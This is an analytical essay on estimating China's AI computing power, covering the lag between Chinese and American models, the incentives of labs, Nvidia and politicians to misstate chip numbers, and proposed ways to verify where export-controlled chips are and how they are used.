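Some people judge Chinese compute by the quality of Chinese models. Most estimates from 2026 measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months. In January, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In the spring, DeepSeek described V4 as three to six months behind, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated about eight.

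*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a finding that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months. If quality depended only on the size of the final training run, a lag of three months would mean that DeepSeek trained with about 70 per cent as much compute as the best American labs, and a lag of eight months would mean about 40 per cent.

This is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI's estimates of the chips and time used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, imply about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, roughly thirty times the figure for V4. Yet V4, released about a year later, does better on most tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had another year of improved methods to draw on, and reasoning models also get better answers by generating more text for each question. Distillation may have helped some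 labs too, and any lab can tune a model for well-known tests.

Plenty of compute doesn't guarantee a good model. Meta's lab had the equivalent of about a million H100 chips at the end of 2025, probably more than any Chinese lab, but its Llama 4 models were weaker than DeepSeek's. Even if we could infer the exact size of a final training run from a model's quality, we would still know little about how much compute the lab used for experiments or for serving users.

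### Who gains from which number

Labs have reasons to misstate their computing power. A Chinese lab looks more impressive if it made a strong model with few chips, and it has good reason not to disclose smuggled ones. Complaining of a shortage also helps when it wants chips or money. Lin Junyang's remark that American labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute may be accurate, but Alibaba would also benefit if officials believed it.

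Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, so it benefits if people think export controls achieve little. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, has claimed that China already has enough compute to build frontier AI, according to ChinaTalk, and that it is "right behind us". Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* disagrees with the second claim, partly because leading Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia's chips. John Kennedy, a Republican senator, skipped a meeting with Huang in December 2025 and said of him, "I don't consider him to be an objective, credible source" (AP, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race*, 2025).

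Nvidia also benefits if people think smuggling is rare. In the autumn of 2026 Huang said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 3 December he admitted to the Senate Banking Committee that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, and said Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. But he still said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The admission is better evidence than the earlier assurances because it went against his interests.

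Nvidia's critics exaggerate too. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the company of selling "nearly a million advanced chips to China" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She may have meant the 879,000 chips that BIS approved, but most of those had not reached a Chinese data centre, and some were AMD's.

Chinese officials can present a large national computing total as a success, and American officials can present a small Chinese total as proof that their export controls work. American officials who want a bigger enforcement budget have a reason to stress smuggling instead.

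The same conflict affects people who argue about policy. A supporter of export controls can use a low total to argue that they work, or a high estimate of smuggling to argue for stricter ones. An opponent can argue that China has plenty of chips anyway, or that it has so few that it will have to build its own industry. Someone's position therefore doesn't show whether their estimates are likely to be too high or too low. It's more useful to check whether their assumptions hurt their own case. McGuire, who supports the controls, assumed twice the highest public estimate of Huawei's 2025 output and still found Huawei far behind Nvidia.

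Researchers also have policy interests. ChinaTalk cites the wide ranges in its own estimates as a reason for the government to make cloud companies identify their customers. Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS smuggling estimate, also proposes ways to enforce the controls. This doesn't make their estimates wrong, and both explain their assumptions in enough detail for others to substitute their own.

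### Checking where chips are

Several kinds of evidence could narrow these ranges, but few would show how a lab divides its compute:

| Evidence | Where chips are | Who uses them | Training or serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Yes, once online | No | No |
| Inspections | Yes, at known sites | Sometimes | No |
| Cloud customer records | Yes, for one provider | Yes, unless the customer is a front | No |
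| Workload records | Yes, for one provider | Only with customer records | Partly |
| Audited accounts | No | Yes, for the company itself | Yes, in money |

In the location check that Avellar and Grunewald describe, a server in a known place contacts a chip, the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. A slow reply proves less, because the network may just be busy.

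Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is very little for Nvidia. But a smuggler could take over one of the timing servers or manipulate the connection. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) see theft of the chip's secret key as the main danger, because the thief could then answer the location checks from anywhere. The method also can't find a chip in a warehouse or on a ship. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026 but has not become law.

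On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool uses a small program on each server to send data about the chips to an Nvidia cloud service (NVIDIA, 2026). The operator can use the data to show BIS auditors which chips it has and where they are. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. That is less than 2 per cent of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

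Nvidia hasn't announced when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to operators who refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). The tool works with Hopper chips such as the H100, but it can prove a chip's identity cryptographically only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). When the tool was entirely voluntary, Jacobs doubted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia now has some leverage, because cloud companies in South-East Asia already have to enrol to become official partners, which gives them preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

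If the requirement works, it will reveal when a known customer's chips are missing, but not where they went, because people running smuggled chips in China are unlikely to install the program. It also doesn't cover Huawei's chips. Even confirming that a chip is in the right building in Malaysia doesn't rule out a lab in Beijing using it remotely to train a model.

Inspectors can check chips that are switched off, and they don't have to trust the operator's software. But visits are expensive, and inspectors can be fooled. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly put serial-number stickers on dummy servers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the machines work. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake.

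They also suggest that BIS could pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to an American embassy. This would need surprisingly few requests. If a share *f* of a company's chips is missing, the chance that *n* requests include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Nvidia's count left about 37 per cent of Megaspeed's chips unaccounted for. If all of those were missing, ten requests to verify randomly chosen chips would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 per cent were missing, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would need about 300 requests for a 95 per cent chance. This kind of checking would require a central register of chips and their owners, which BIS doesn't yet have.

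Inspections also miss undeclared sites. Avellar and Grunewald point out that international nuclear inspectors failed to find Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s partly because they concentrated on particular facilities. American inspectors have even less chance of surveying the data centres inside China, where most of its chips are.

### Checking who uses them, and for what

Customer records at cloud companies would help most with rented chips. Ansari notes that providers already record the type of chip, the hours used and the network connections for billing. If providers had to report these hours by customer and name each customer's ultimate owner, King's range would be much narrower. The November 2026 rule requires suppliers to ask about data centres' customers, but it doesn't produce a public total. A lab could still rent through a front company or split its work among several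 providers, so the providers would have to compare records.

Billing records don't show what a customer did with the chips. Finding out requires workload records, such as job logs or measurements of power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training from such signals with 95 per cent accuracy. If its error rate were the same for training and other work, and training really took 80 per cent of a lab's chip time, the measured share would be 77 per cent. That would be much better than current knowledge. But nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who try to fool it, and it might misclassify the text generation in reinforcement learning, which is part of training, as serving.

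Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter system for international agreements. A data centre would keep a register of everything its chips do, and a verifier would rerun some of the jobs to check the register. They also suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could serve users efficiently but could not work together on a large training run, although they could still generate answers for reinforcement learning. Chinese labs would have to agree to this, and they have little reason to while the United States is trying to restrict their supply of chips.

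Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even then, the total would not show what the operations were for.

Audited accounts are the only evidence on this list that already shows how Chinese labs split their compute, and directors who publish false ones risk prosecution. But the accounts report spending, which is hard to convert into a number of chips. MiniMax spent $142 million on development compute in the first nine months of 2025. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that would rent 7,200 to 14,400 H100s for the whole period. Companies also differ in what they count as development and what they count as serving, as Anthropic's internal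 use of Claude and Z.ai's sales to customers with their own servers show.

More Chinese chip designers plan to list their shares, and ChinaTalk expects the listing documents to improve estimates of domestic chip production. The biggest gap in public information is about the AI labs. DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance are private, and the published accounts of Alibaba and Tencent don't separate the cost of training models from the cost of running them.
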